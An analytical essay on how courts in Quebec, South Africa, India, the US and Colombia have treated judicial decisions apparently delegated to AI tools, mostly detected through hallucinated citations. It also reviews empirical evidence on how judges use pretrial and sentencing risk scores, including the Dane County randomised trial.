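India's draft regulations do not settle whether a ruling stands after a judge has used AI in a prohibited way. Courts in several countries have faced that question without rules written for it, and have relied on older law about fair hearings and who may decide a case. They ask whether the person appointed to decide exercised her own judgment. A losing party can rarely see how a judge reached her decision, so most of the evidence of delegation to AI has come from citations to cases that do not exist.

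### Clerks and arbitrators' assistants

Judges and arbitrators relied on other people's drafts long before language models existed. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls assisting Peter Reynolds, the arbitrator (a private decision-maker whom the parties choose instead of a court) in a South African dispute, as a trainee in 1999. Reynolds explained his view of the dispute and how he wanted the award written. Milo wrote a first draft, which Reynolds restructured and to which he made substantive edits. The losing company learned of the draft from Reynolds's detailed bill and argued that he had delegated his decision.

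South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the argument. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. The assistant could never make the decision, however. The court's test was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

By that standard, the order of events matters a lot. Reynolds formed a view, gave directions and then revised the text. A judge who has a language model write up a decision she has already made is in a similar position, but a judge who asks the model what to decide is not.

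Whether delegation to AI is justified also depends on the parties' consent. Milo describes a service that the American Arbitration Association introduced in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. An AI tool summarises the submissions, the parties check the summary, and the tool drafts an award that a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises. A judge in a criminal court cannot rely on consent to justify the same arrangement, because the defendant, unlike the parties who sign up for this service, has not chosen it.

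### Decisions that courts have upheld

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a case in which the sentencing judge had mentioned the defendant's high risk score from COMPAS. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after pleading guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. He argued that the judge's reference to the score violated his right to due process, partly because trade secrecy prevented him from examining how COMPAS worked.

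The court upheld the sentence. It held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. His statement is weak evidence that the score made no difference, because a judge cannot easily tell how much a score has influenced him.

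In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a Cartagena judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge had decided that a child with autism should not have to pay certain medical fees, and had included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the judgment. The Court found no violation of due process because he had reached his decision and worked out his reasons before using ChatGPT. His openness helped him, since the Court could compare his own reasoning with ChatGPT's answers. The Court also told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines on AI.

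### The Quebec award

The most detailed judicial analysis of delegation to AI is in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (22 April 2026). A care home, Centre de Santé Osman, sought about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for 23 months in which it had offered places but received no payment. Under the governing agreement, the home had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement. The authority refused to pay in November 2021, and the home's association gave notice in August 2024. The parties took the dispute to Michel Jeanniot, an arbitrator from an agreed list of ten. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

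Quebec's courts may not review whether an arbitrator got the law right, so even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award stands. But they can annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure. The home and its association argued that Jeanniot had broken that procedure by delegating part of his decision to generative AI.

Their evidence was in Jeanniot's footnotes, where he had quoted a legal scholar's article that nobody could find. He had also cited three court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and an arbitral award that did not exist. A real ruling with a similar number to the award dealt with a 30-day limit set by Quebec's Labour Code, but Jeanniot had cited the award for a limit set by contract. These five citations were the only ones supporting his own reasoning. The others appeared where he summarised the parties' arguments.

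The health authority replied that the law does not list AI use as a ground for annulment. Justice Martin Sheehan agreed but thought that any significant breach of the agreed procedure can be enough for annulment. The authority also objected that no expert had shown that Jeanniot used AI. Sheehan answered that a civil claim needs proof only on the balance of probabilities, and that anyone could look up the false references.

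The authority's last argument relied on Federal Court rulings that had upheld visa decisions made with the help of Chinook, a spreadsheet tool for Canadian immigration officers. Sheehan found that those rulings did not help the authority, because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision. According to the immigration department, Chinook only displays information and contains no AI.

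Sheehan gave several reasons why an arbitrator must write his own decision. The parties choose him for his expertise and integrity, so they are entitled to his decision. He must keep his deliberations confidential, and public trust in arbitration depends on his doing the work himself. Writing is also part of deciding. Sheehan quoted Quebec's Court of Appeal, which observed that a decision-maker often discovers only while trying to write reasons that her first impression was wrong. The judgment relies heavily on this last reason. If writing reasons tests a decision, an arbitrator who lets a tool write them has skipped part of deciding, even if he chose the winner himself.

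Sheehan accepted that a decision-maker may use research assistants, clerks and translators and consult colleagues, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the drafting and nobody else takes control of it. He also saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool.

To decide whether to annul the award, Sheehan weighed the nature of the breach, the damage to the integrity of the proceedings and the effect on the award. The false authorities were central to Jeanniot's reasoning, and a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have made him reconsider. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". He annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

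False citations do not prove that Jeanniot delegated the decision to AI. He may have decided for himself that a notice nearly three years late was too late, then used AI to find support. Genuine law might also have led him to the same result, since Sheehan noted in the judgment that the Court of Appeal had upheld contracts requiring notice of a claim within a fixed time. But another arbitrator had apparently reached a different conclusion on the same issue, so the outcome was not certain. Sheehan's ruling makes most sense if the harm to the parties was that they did not get the reasoned decision they had been promised, regardless of who deserved to win.

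Sheehan said that a court could still let an award stand if the arbitrator's use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. He left open whether an appeal court, which can examine whether a decision is correct, might uphold a sound one despite the breach.

The reasoning may influence courts outside Canada. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the ruling as apparently the first by a state court to set aside an AI-drafted award. It notes that the Quebec provision closely mirrors one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards. Most courts applying the treaty require a substantial defect or a causal link between the defect and the award, which is close to what Sheehan required.

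The court reasoned that computer programs are unfit for discretionary decisions because they follow programmed logic towards a predetermined result. This description will become outdated, since it fits a fixed scorecard much better than a language model. The finding of delegation does not depend on it, because the parties had not appointed either kind of machine.

### Eleven discrepancies in a South African judgment

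Three months later, in *FJL v TGO* (2026), the High Court of South Africa let a decision stand despite similar evidence. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a public one. An acting judge ruled that they should stay at the private school, and then ordered that his ruling take effect while the father appealed. The father challenged that second order before three judges.

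Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers listed 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's reasons. The mother's lawyers and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates agreed that the list was accurate. In some places the acting judge had given the wrong reference for a real case, and in others he had quoted a real case and added a passage from a different one. He had also cited "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", a case that does not exist, in five paragraphs. None of these errors came from the mother's lawyer, although the acting judge had attributed some of the references to her.

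Two of the three judges upheld the order as correct and declined to discuss AI. Both sides had accepted that the errors did not make the order void. Justice Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She called AI hallucination the "most plausible explanation", certainly for the Lubbe case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used AI. He had not yet had a chance to respond, and she thought it improper to question him without the parties present.

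Opperman based her analysis on section 34 of South Africa's Constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided "by the application of law" in a fair public hearing before a court. The first of her two arguments is that law must be something other people can find and check. "Names of non-existent cases are not law", she wrote, so a judge who applies them has not given the parties what section 34 promises. This argument applies whether a chatbot or a careless clerk invented the case.

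A judgment must contain the judge's considered view. If Opperman had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the father's right to be heard by a court and of the judge's oath of office. This would apply even to an AI-written judgment with flawless citations. According to Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, no South African judge seems to have said before that letting a machine decide a case would violate the Constitution. Opperman's remark does not bind later courts, because she had not found that a machine made the decision.

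Opperman then assessed the enforcement order afresh, using real authorities. The father had stopped paying the school fees while his application to reduce his maintenance payments was pending, and the children's enrolment had lapsed. Moving them mid-year would have caused harm that no later order could undo. The father therefore received the lawful consideration he was owed, but she confirmed the order against him.

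Opperman dealt separately with the acting judge's conduct, saying she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, to investigate as possible professional misconduct. Acting judges in South Africa serve temporarily and remain registered as lawyers, so the Council keeps its authority over them during and after their term. The judiciary's complaints body can also consider complaints against them, but its powers are least certain once their term ends.

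### India's zero tolerance

India's courts have disagreed about whether a false citation matters if the result is right. In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (Supreme Court of India, 2026), a trial court had appointed a lawyer to record the physical features of a property, and the defendants objected to his report. The trial judge dismissed their objections in August 2025, relying on four rulings that did not exist. She later reported that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had cited the rulings in good faith.

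The High Court of Andhra Pradesh upheld a judge's order that contained fake citations generated by AI, but cautioned against the practice. It held that non-existent citations do not invalidate an order if the judge considered the correct law and applied it properly (Arora, 2026, *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Citations Doesn't Vitiate Order If Correct Law Applied*).

On 27 February 2026, two Supreme Court judges took a harsher view, declaring that basing a decision on fake judgments is misconduct, not a mere error. They temporarily stopped the trial court from acting on the report and asked the Attorney General, the Solicitor General and the Bar Council for their views. The order was interim, so it did not settle the final outcome for the ruling or the judge.

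The same two judges went further on 2 July in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). One of them was Justice Narasimha, who heads the committee behind India's draft regulations. A tribunal in Mumbai had cited six authorities in its decision to open insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another company's loans. Three did not exist, and the other three were real cases to which the tribunal had attributed invented paragraphs. The bank stated that its lawyers had supplied none of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal then repeated the list without noticing the errors.

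The Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' decisions. It held that a ruling based on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law" and must be set aside even if only "an iota" of fake material entered the process, whether or not that material affected the result. The Court expressed no view on who should win and sent the case back to the tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks.

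This rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check every citation. It also spares the losing party from guessing what the judge would have decided without the fake cases. But the bank had to start over almost two years after the tribunal's first order, through no apparent fault of its own. If the rule is taken literally, one false reference in a long footnote would have the same effect as an entire judgment built on invented law.

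The rule also targets hallucination more than delegation. A ruling is set aside if it contains one fake citation, even when the judge worked through the whole file, while an accurate AI draft that a judge signed unread stands, at least under this rule. The court insists on a human in the loop at every stage, but its test for setting aside a ruling depends only on whether the ruling contains fake material.

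### Rulings that judges withdrew themselves

In the United States, two federal judges corrected their own rulings in July 2025. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out errors in it, including invented quotations. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public education. An intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's opinion, and a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity for Wingate's order. Both judges later answered an inquiry from Senator Grassley about the drafts, which had skipped their usual review.

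A judge may let staff draft decisions only because the judge then reviews the drafts, and that review had failed in both cases. Withdrawing the decision is the fastest remedy and spares the parties an appeal. But the judge alone then decides how much of the original reasoning to keep, and no other court has to rule on whether there was a delegation.

### What the tests share and where they differ

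| Case | Evidence of AI's role | What the court examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin | The judge mentioned the score | Whether other factors independently supported the sentence | Sentence upheld |
| T-323, Colombia | The judge quoted ChatGPT | Whether he had reasoned for himself | No violation found |
| *ARIHQ*, Quebec | Invented authorities | How serious the breach was and whether it affected the award | Annulled, new arbitrator |
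| *Gummadi Usha Rani*, High Court | Invented authorities and the judge's own account | Whether the correct law supported the order | Upheld, then taken up by the Supreme Court |
| *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, India | Invented authorities | Whether fake precedents entered the decision | Set aside, new decision |
| *FJL v TGO*, Opperman's opinion | Invented and inaccurate authorities | Whether real law supported the order | Upheld, conduct referred |

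All these courts accept that a decision-maker may use help but must still decide for herself. They disagree about what remedy a party should receive when the decision-maker may not have done so. The High Court of Andhra Pradesh was satisfied with a correct result. Sheehan would annul a decision if the failure was serious and probably affected it, while India's Supreme Court does not consider whether the failure affected the decision.

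Suppose the bail judge detains the burglary suspect and cites one non-existent case on the meaning of "substantial risk". A court following Sheehan's approach would ask how central that case was to her reasons. Under Opperman's approach, the appeal judges would decide bail again themselves, using real law. India's rule would void the order and return the case for a new hearing. For a man in jail, an immediate fresh decision is probably best, provided the appeal judges have everything they need. They could read the letter about his old address, but after a three-week trial they could not easily replace a judge who had watched the witnesses testify, and a rehearing might be the only adequate remedy.

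An interim remedy can limit the damage while a court reviews the challenged rulings. ENSafrica's *Ghost authorities* describes another South African case, in which three municipal employees faced a disciplinary hearing whose chairperson had cited non-existent cases. According to Opperman, the court paused the disciplinary proceedings until another court could review the rulings. Disciplining a judge protects the parties in future cases but does not help the person who has already lost. An isolated mistake after a real attempt to check deserves milder discipline than signing drafts unread for months.

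### Why delegation is hard to prove

Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, calls the invented authorities in the Quebec case the "smoking gun". Anyone with a legal database can check for such evidence, without access to the judge's computer. But it reveals only careless delegation. If the tool had cited five real cases accurately, the care home would probably have had no evidence that Jeanniot had used AI, even if he had thought no more about the case himself. As hallucinations become rarer, fewer delegations will be detectable this way.

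False citations can also lead a court to infer AI use where there was none. People mistyped case references long before AI, and some of the South African discrepancies, such as a real case with the wrong report number, could be ordinary mistakes. The non-existent Lubbe case is much harder to explain as a typing error. A court should look at the whole pattern of errors, as Opperman did, and treat a single wrong number as weak evidence of AI use.

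Delegation to AI is legally harder to prove against a judge than against an arbitrator. Webber Wentzel notes that South African law presumes that judges honour their oath unless there is cogent evidence to the contrary. The best evidence would be in the judge's notes, drafts and chatbot history, but a losing party cannot obtain these records because deliberations are confidential. Sheehan could infer delegation on the balance of probabilities, whereas Opperman, with a comparable list of errors, went no further than identifying the most plausible explanation.

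A court could examine the reasons given for a decision instead of who or what wrote them. Webber Wentzel cites a recent Constitutional Court ruling, *Vodacom v Makate*, under which proper consideration is part of a fair hearing. If a bail judge's order never mentions a letter about an old address, for example, the suspect can complain about the omission without proving who wrote the order. This is a good remedy for a poor AI draft but does little about a good one, because a good draft would discuss the letter.

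Webber Wentzel also suggests treating a judgment as machine-made if the judge "draws so heavily" on the AI output that the judge did not personally give the case the required consideration. This resembles the SCHUFA test for credit scores. But such reliance may be harder to detect in a judgment, because an appeal court usually has only one to examine, whereas a lender's refusals form a pattern across thousands of applications.

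### What disclosure and logs would add

A duty to disclose AI use would give the losing party a starting point for a challenge. Courts' ethical guidelines differ on whether judges should have this duty, and the law firm Webber Wentzel knows of no binding instrument that imposes it. South Africa may become an exception. According to media reports cited by the firm, a draft policy would require judicial officers to disclose any material contribution by generative AI to a court document, including which tool they used and what it contributed. An appeal court could then test the judge's account instead of having to reconstruct how she used AI.

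Disclosure depends on the judge being honest and knowing what her staff did. In the two American cases, a statement about AI use from the judge on the day of the ruling might have been sincere but wrong. Judges also have less reason to disclose AI use if doing so invites an appeal while silence is usually safe, and careful judges will then attract more challenges than careless ones. A duty to disclose therefore needs a penalty for concealment, and appeal courts must be willing to uphold rulings in which a judge used AI properly, as Colombia's Constitutional Court did.

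Logs would depend less on memory. A court's approved system could record when the judge opened the file, what she asked, what the tool produced and what she changed. In the burglary case, the log might show that she wrote "release, summons went to old address" before requesting a draft, or that she asked for a decision and signed the reply 40 seconds later. If the Quebec arbitrator had reached his own conclusion first, he could have used such a record to defend himself. The log would not cover chatbots outside the approved system.

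Keeping logs of a judge's AI prompts and disclosing them to the parties would weaken the secrecy of deliberation. A judge tests ideas that she later rejects, and she may ask a tool for the best argument against her own provisional view. If losing parties could read those prompts, they would quote her abandoned ideas on appeal, and judges might stop asking the questions that make them doubt a first impression. Whoever stores the logs could also learn how a judge is leaning before she rules, which would be especially dangerous if a government ministry or a software company held them.

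But secrecy is a poor reason for having no record at all. Quebec's Court of Appeal, in a passage Sheehan quotes, explained that arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret so that the award reflects only their own opinion. A rule with that purpose should not protect an arbitrator who let AI form that opinion. Sheehan also noted that a decision-maker who enters case information into an AI tool may herself be breaching the secrecy of deliberations.

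As a reasonable compromise, the judiciary could preserve the logs under seal for as long as an appeal is possible. A judge with no role in the case could open them if a party produced specific grounds for suspicion, such as an invented authority or a ruling issued minutes after a long hearing. That judge could then report, without releasing the prompts, whether the logs supported the claim of delegation. This would do little for a party whose judge had waited a plausible time before signing a fluent and accurate AI draft, because the party would have no grounds for asking for the logs to be opened.

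## Evidence on how judges use risk scores

A single ruling, such as the sentence in *Loomis*, rarely shows how much a risk score influenced the judge. Researchers with thousands of cases can compare what judges decide with and without a score. In their 2026 review of this work, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

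The review separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge working alone, and what happens when a judge receives its advice. It compares these to the stages of testing a drug, from basic safety to a large trial on patients. A tool can pass one stage and fail the next. For example, it may predict better than judges do but change nothing, because judges ignore it or depart from it in the wrong cases. Human oversight depends mostly on the third question, and the review describes research on that question as still at an early stage.

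### How a score reaches the judge

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports that by 2022, eleven American states used pretrial risk tools statewide, and 228 counties in other states also used them. A pretrial officer usually checks the defendant's record, interviews the defendant and enters the data into software that produces the score. The officer then presents the score at a hearing that typically lasts about five minutes.

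*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes one such report from a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. The tool adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It produces one total for the risk of missed court dates, from 0 to 73, and another for the risk of new arrests, from 0 to 30. It then converts each total to a score from 1 to 6 and bases its recommendation on the two scores. It recommends detention whenever the new-arrest score is 6, and otherwise recommends release, with or without regular check-ins.

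Judges see a report with the two short scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. It also includes information that the tool ignores, such as the defendant's race and address and a description of the charges. The pretrial officer recommends departing from the tool in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. Judges in this city generally decide from the report before the hearing, where the defendant appears by video from the jail. The burglary suspect could explain the old address only after the judge had decided.

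A recommendation can influence a judge separately from the prediction behind it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that these recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a burglary, the judge can point out that the official tool recommended release.

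### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, which hosted the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the design and final results. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a random half of eligible first hearings included a report from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and the other half did not. When there was a report, the lawyers on both sides saw it, as did the court commissioner, a judicial officer who runs these hearings.

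The report gave scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missed court dates and the risk of new crimes, and a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula combined these with local policy and resources to produce a non-binding recommendation. The commissioner chose mainly between a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The software could calculate a recommendation for every case, so the researchers could compare the commissioner's decision with the recommendation even when the commissioner had not seen the recommendation.

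| Recommendation and decision | Commissioner did not see it (943 cases) | Commissioner saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, commissioner chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended signature bond, commissioner chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but in these interim data that is roughly the agreement rate for commissioners who never saw the recommendation. Commissioners who did see it agreed 75.5% of the time, so showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Most of the 75.5% therefore does not reflect reliance on the tool, since commissioners would have agreed with it about 70% of the time without seeing its recommendation.

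Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as the correct decision if the person would have missed court or committed a new crime on a signature bond, and a signature bond as correct otherwise. By this measure, the tool's recommendations did not significantly improve the commissioners' accuracy, and the commissioners did not reliably override the incorrect ones. But replacing the commissioners with the tool would have made decisions worse, because the tool would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. In 162 of the 232 cases where a commissioner rejected a recommendation they were shown, the tool had proposed the harsher option.

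An earlier analysis of the same trial by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. Its preliminary data suggested that the PSA may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, while racial differences hardly changed. The later analysis found no significant change in accuracy for either sex.

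The final results show that the score influenced some decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 for risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group committed a recorded new crime, a gap that chance can explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not differ significantly between the groups.

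Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have sorted defendants poorly, since those with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have made little difference. They estimate, for example, that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect commissioner using a perfect tool could have prevented little misconduct, and the unchanged crime rate is weak evidence about the quality of oversight. The accuracy analysis is better evidence because it measures whether commissioners identified the right people, rather than whether bail changed their behaviour.

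PBS Wisconsin described one hearing in the county at which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash from a man with three pending cases and a missed court date. The commissioner thought it a close call and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." Deferring to the score in a close case is a reasonable way to use advice, and it fits a tool that changes a small share of decisions. But defendants sometimes heard about the score this way, whereas the analysis assumes that the score affects their later behaviour only through the commissioner's decision.

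According to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county provided the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. It did not wait for the results of the study, which still had a two-year follow-up period ahead.

### The missing outcomes

The quality of bail decisions is hard to measure because the judge's decision determines which outcomes enter the data, and nobody sees what a detained person would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

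Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them abscond, a rate of 15%. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the people the judge released, of whom 9 absconded, and 10 people the judge jailed. The algorithm's rate would be 11% (9 of 80) if all 10 would have returned for trial, and 24% (19 of 80) if all 10 would have absconded. The court's records are therefore not enough to determine whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm.

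If judges notice something relevant that the tool does not record, researchers cannot assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. For example, two men may both score 4, but the judge jails only the one who has just told a relative that he plans to leave the country. The released man's good behaviour is then a poor guide to what the jailed man would have done.

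Randomisation solves part of the problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each half, *N*, would behave well if released. Without the score, judges release 600 of these people and unnecessarily detain *N* − 600. With the score, they release 620 and unnecessarily detain *N* − 620. The score therefore reduces unnecessary detentions by 20, whatever *N* is. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning, with cash bail in place of detention, to measure the change in accuracy without knowing how accurate the commissioners were in either half.

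Comparing commissioners with the tool acting alone is harder, because the trial had no cases decided by the tool alone. The researchers could calculate only a range of possible results, but it was narrow enough to show that the tool would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' decisions did.

### Whether overrides beat the algorithm

In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Cases went to whichever judge was on shift, so judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted defendants' misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) against judges' release rates, then extended the line to 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would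 have been if judges had released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate how much misconduct would result from following the algorithm at any release rate.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a strict judge wouldn't look skilful merely because she releases few people. A judge who releases 80% of defendants does better than the algorithm only if she picks a safer 80% than it would.

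An estimated 90% of judges had more misconduct among the people they released than the algorithm would have had, while the other 10% had less. An estimated 69% of all judges did worse than if they had released the same share of people at random. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The comparison with random release is uncertain because its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to well over 90%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain. It held when the researchers changed their statistical method and their definition of misconduct, but it depends on how they handled the missing outcomes. If they had assumed only the best and worst cases for everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

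These judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and held 12% of those it recommended releasing, so they were clearly still exercising discretion. But judges who outperformed the algorithm did not override it significantly more or less often than the others, so a high override rate does not show whether judges are using their discretion well.

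The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information outside the score. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to warnings from the pretrial officer, which predicted more. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after having a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to race and other demographic factors, while the better judges attached more to mental health, addiction and money. Years of experience did not predict skill, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

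Judges may not have intended some of the recorded overrides. The study counts a defendant as detained if he could not pay his bail, so a judge who set $500 expecting him to pay it appears to have rejected a recommendation to release him. This is arguably still her mistake, since she could have asked what he could afford, but she misjudged his finances rather than his risk. The judges also decided before the hearing, so the study tests how well they improve on a score by reading a short report, not how well they would do after listening to the defendant.

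The results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the tool alone did worse than the commissioners. This is partly because the studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including their tendency to favour cash bail. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant and tested only how well the algorithm ranked people. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still give bad advice if its threshold is set too low. The two places also used different tools, and the one in Dane County appears to have ranked people poorly.

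Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe further evidence that some judges rank risk badly. In a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and others, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut pretrial misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The simulations assume that courts always follow the model, which no judge in the study had used. A court that only gave its judges the model's advice would see smaller gains.

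### Kentucky and Virginia

Older studies followed judges for years after a tool was introduced, longer than the Dane County trial could. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 requiring judges to consider risk assessments, and Megan Stevenson tracked release decisions before and after the change. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told the site that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

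An evaluation after six months would have found that the Kentucky reform had succeeded. Kentucky judges relied on the risk scores less over time, which also runs against the usual worry about automation bias, that people check a machine less as they get used to it.

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response, but that the tool produced no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. In the 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and that they used the scores less over time. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, found that Virginia judges varied greatly in their use of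 the tool and were divided in their attitudes to it.

Sentencing has more than one purpose, so a Virginia judge who departs from the tool is not necessarily making a mistake. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a defendant's age, marriage and employment all predicted more lenient departures. A 22-year-old may score high because young people reoffend more often, but a judge may still give him a shorter sentence because she considers him less to blame. She accepts more risk in return for a punishment she regards as fairer. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that always following the tool would have led to shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. The simulation fills in missing outcomes with the doubtful assumption that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

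Race is harder to defend as a reason for departing from a score. In Virginia, departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Albright's 2019 paper *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient default for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk. Equal scores can therefore lead to unequal treatment even if the tool is fair. But overrides can also reduce inequality. Among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of judges in the mid-Atlantic city had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm would have produced. The judges who predicted misconduct well also tended to be fairer.

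Results were more encouraging in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in 2014. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time, so these results cannot be attributed to the score alone.

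### Deferring too much and overriding badly

A judge overseeing a risk score can fail by accepting a wrong score or by rejecting a right one, and the earlier error model treats these as separate errors. The same judge might make both in one morning, detaining the burglary suspect because his score is high, without asking about the missed court date, and then detaining a low-scoring defendant because he lives in another state.

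Rules on oversight concentrate on the first failure. The EU's AI Act, for example, includes a warning about automation bias but none about bad overrides. This emphasis could do harm. If a court trains its judges to distrust a score and they respond with more overrides of the kind most judges made in the mid-Atlantic city, misconduct will rise and more people will be jailed needlessly.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the available evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores. This seems right on average, given the frequent overrides and the scores' declining influence in Kentucky and Virginia, but judges may still defer in particular situations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned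 to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges had apparently learned nothing new about the defendants, but had more to fear from releasing someone the tool had labelled high risk.

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts in 2022 and 2023 and found that they invoked risk scores selectively, often to justify harsher conditions when they faced heavy caseloads or public scrutiny. A judge who cites a high score in her reasons may therefore have decided on detention before she looked at it. Her decision counts as agreement with the tool, although the tool may not have influenced it.

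Esthappan also cites a 2019 national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually decided in line with a tool they did not usually agree with. Some of them may have been deferring to the tool, while others may have reached the same result for their own reasons, as the commissioners in Dane County often did without seeing the recommendation.

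Excessive deference and bad overrides need different remedies. A court can reduce deference by requiring judges to see the defendant before the score, or by protecting them from blame when a careful release goes wrong. India's proposed ban on scores would also work, but courts would lose whatever the scores add. To avoid bad overrides, judges need to learn which facts outside the score predict anything. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching them to consider what a defendant can afford before setting bail. Courts could also tell judges what happened after they released people against a recommendation. Courts can't give the same feedback about people who were detained, so it would mainly teach judges about their lenient mistakes and could make them harsher.

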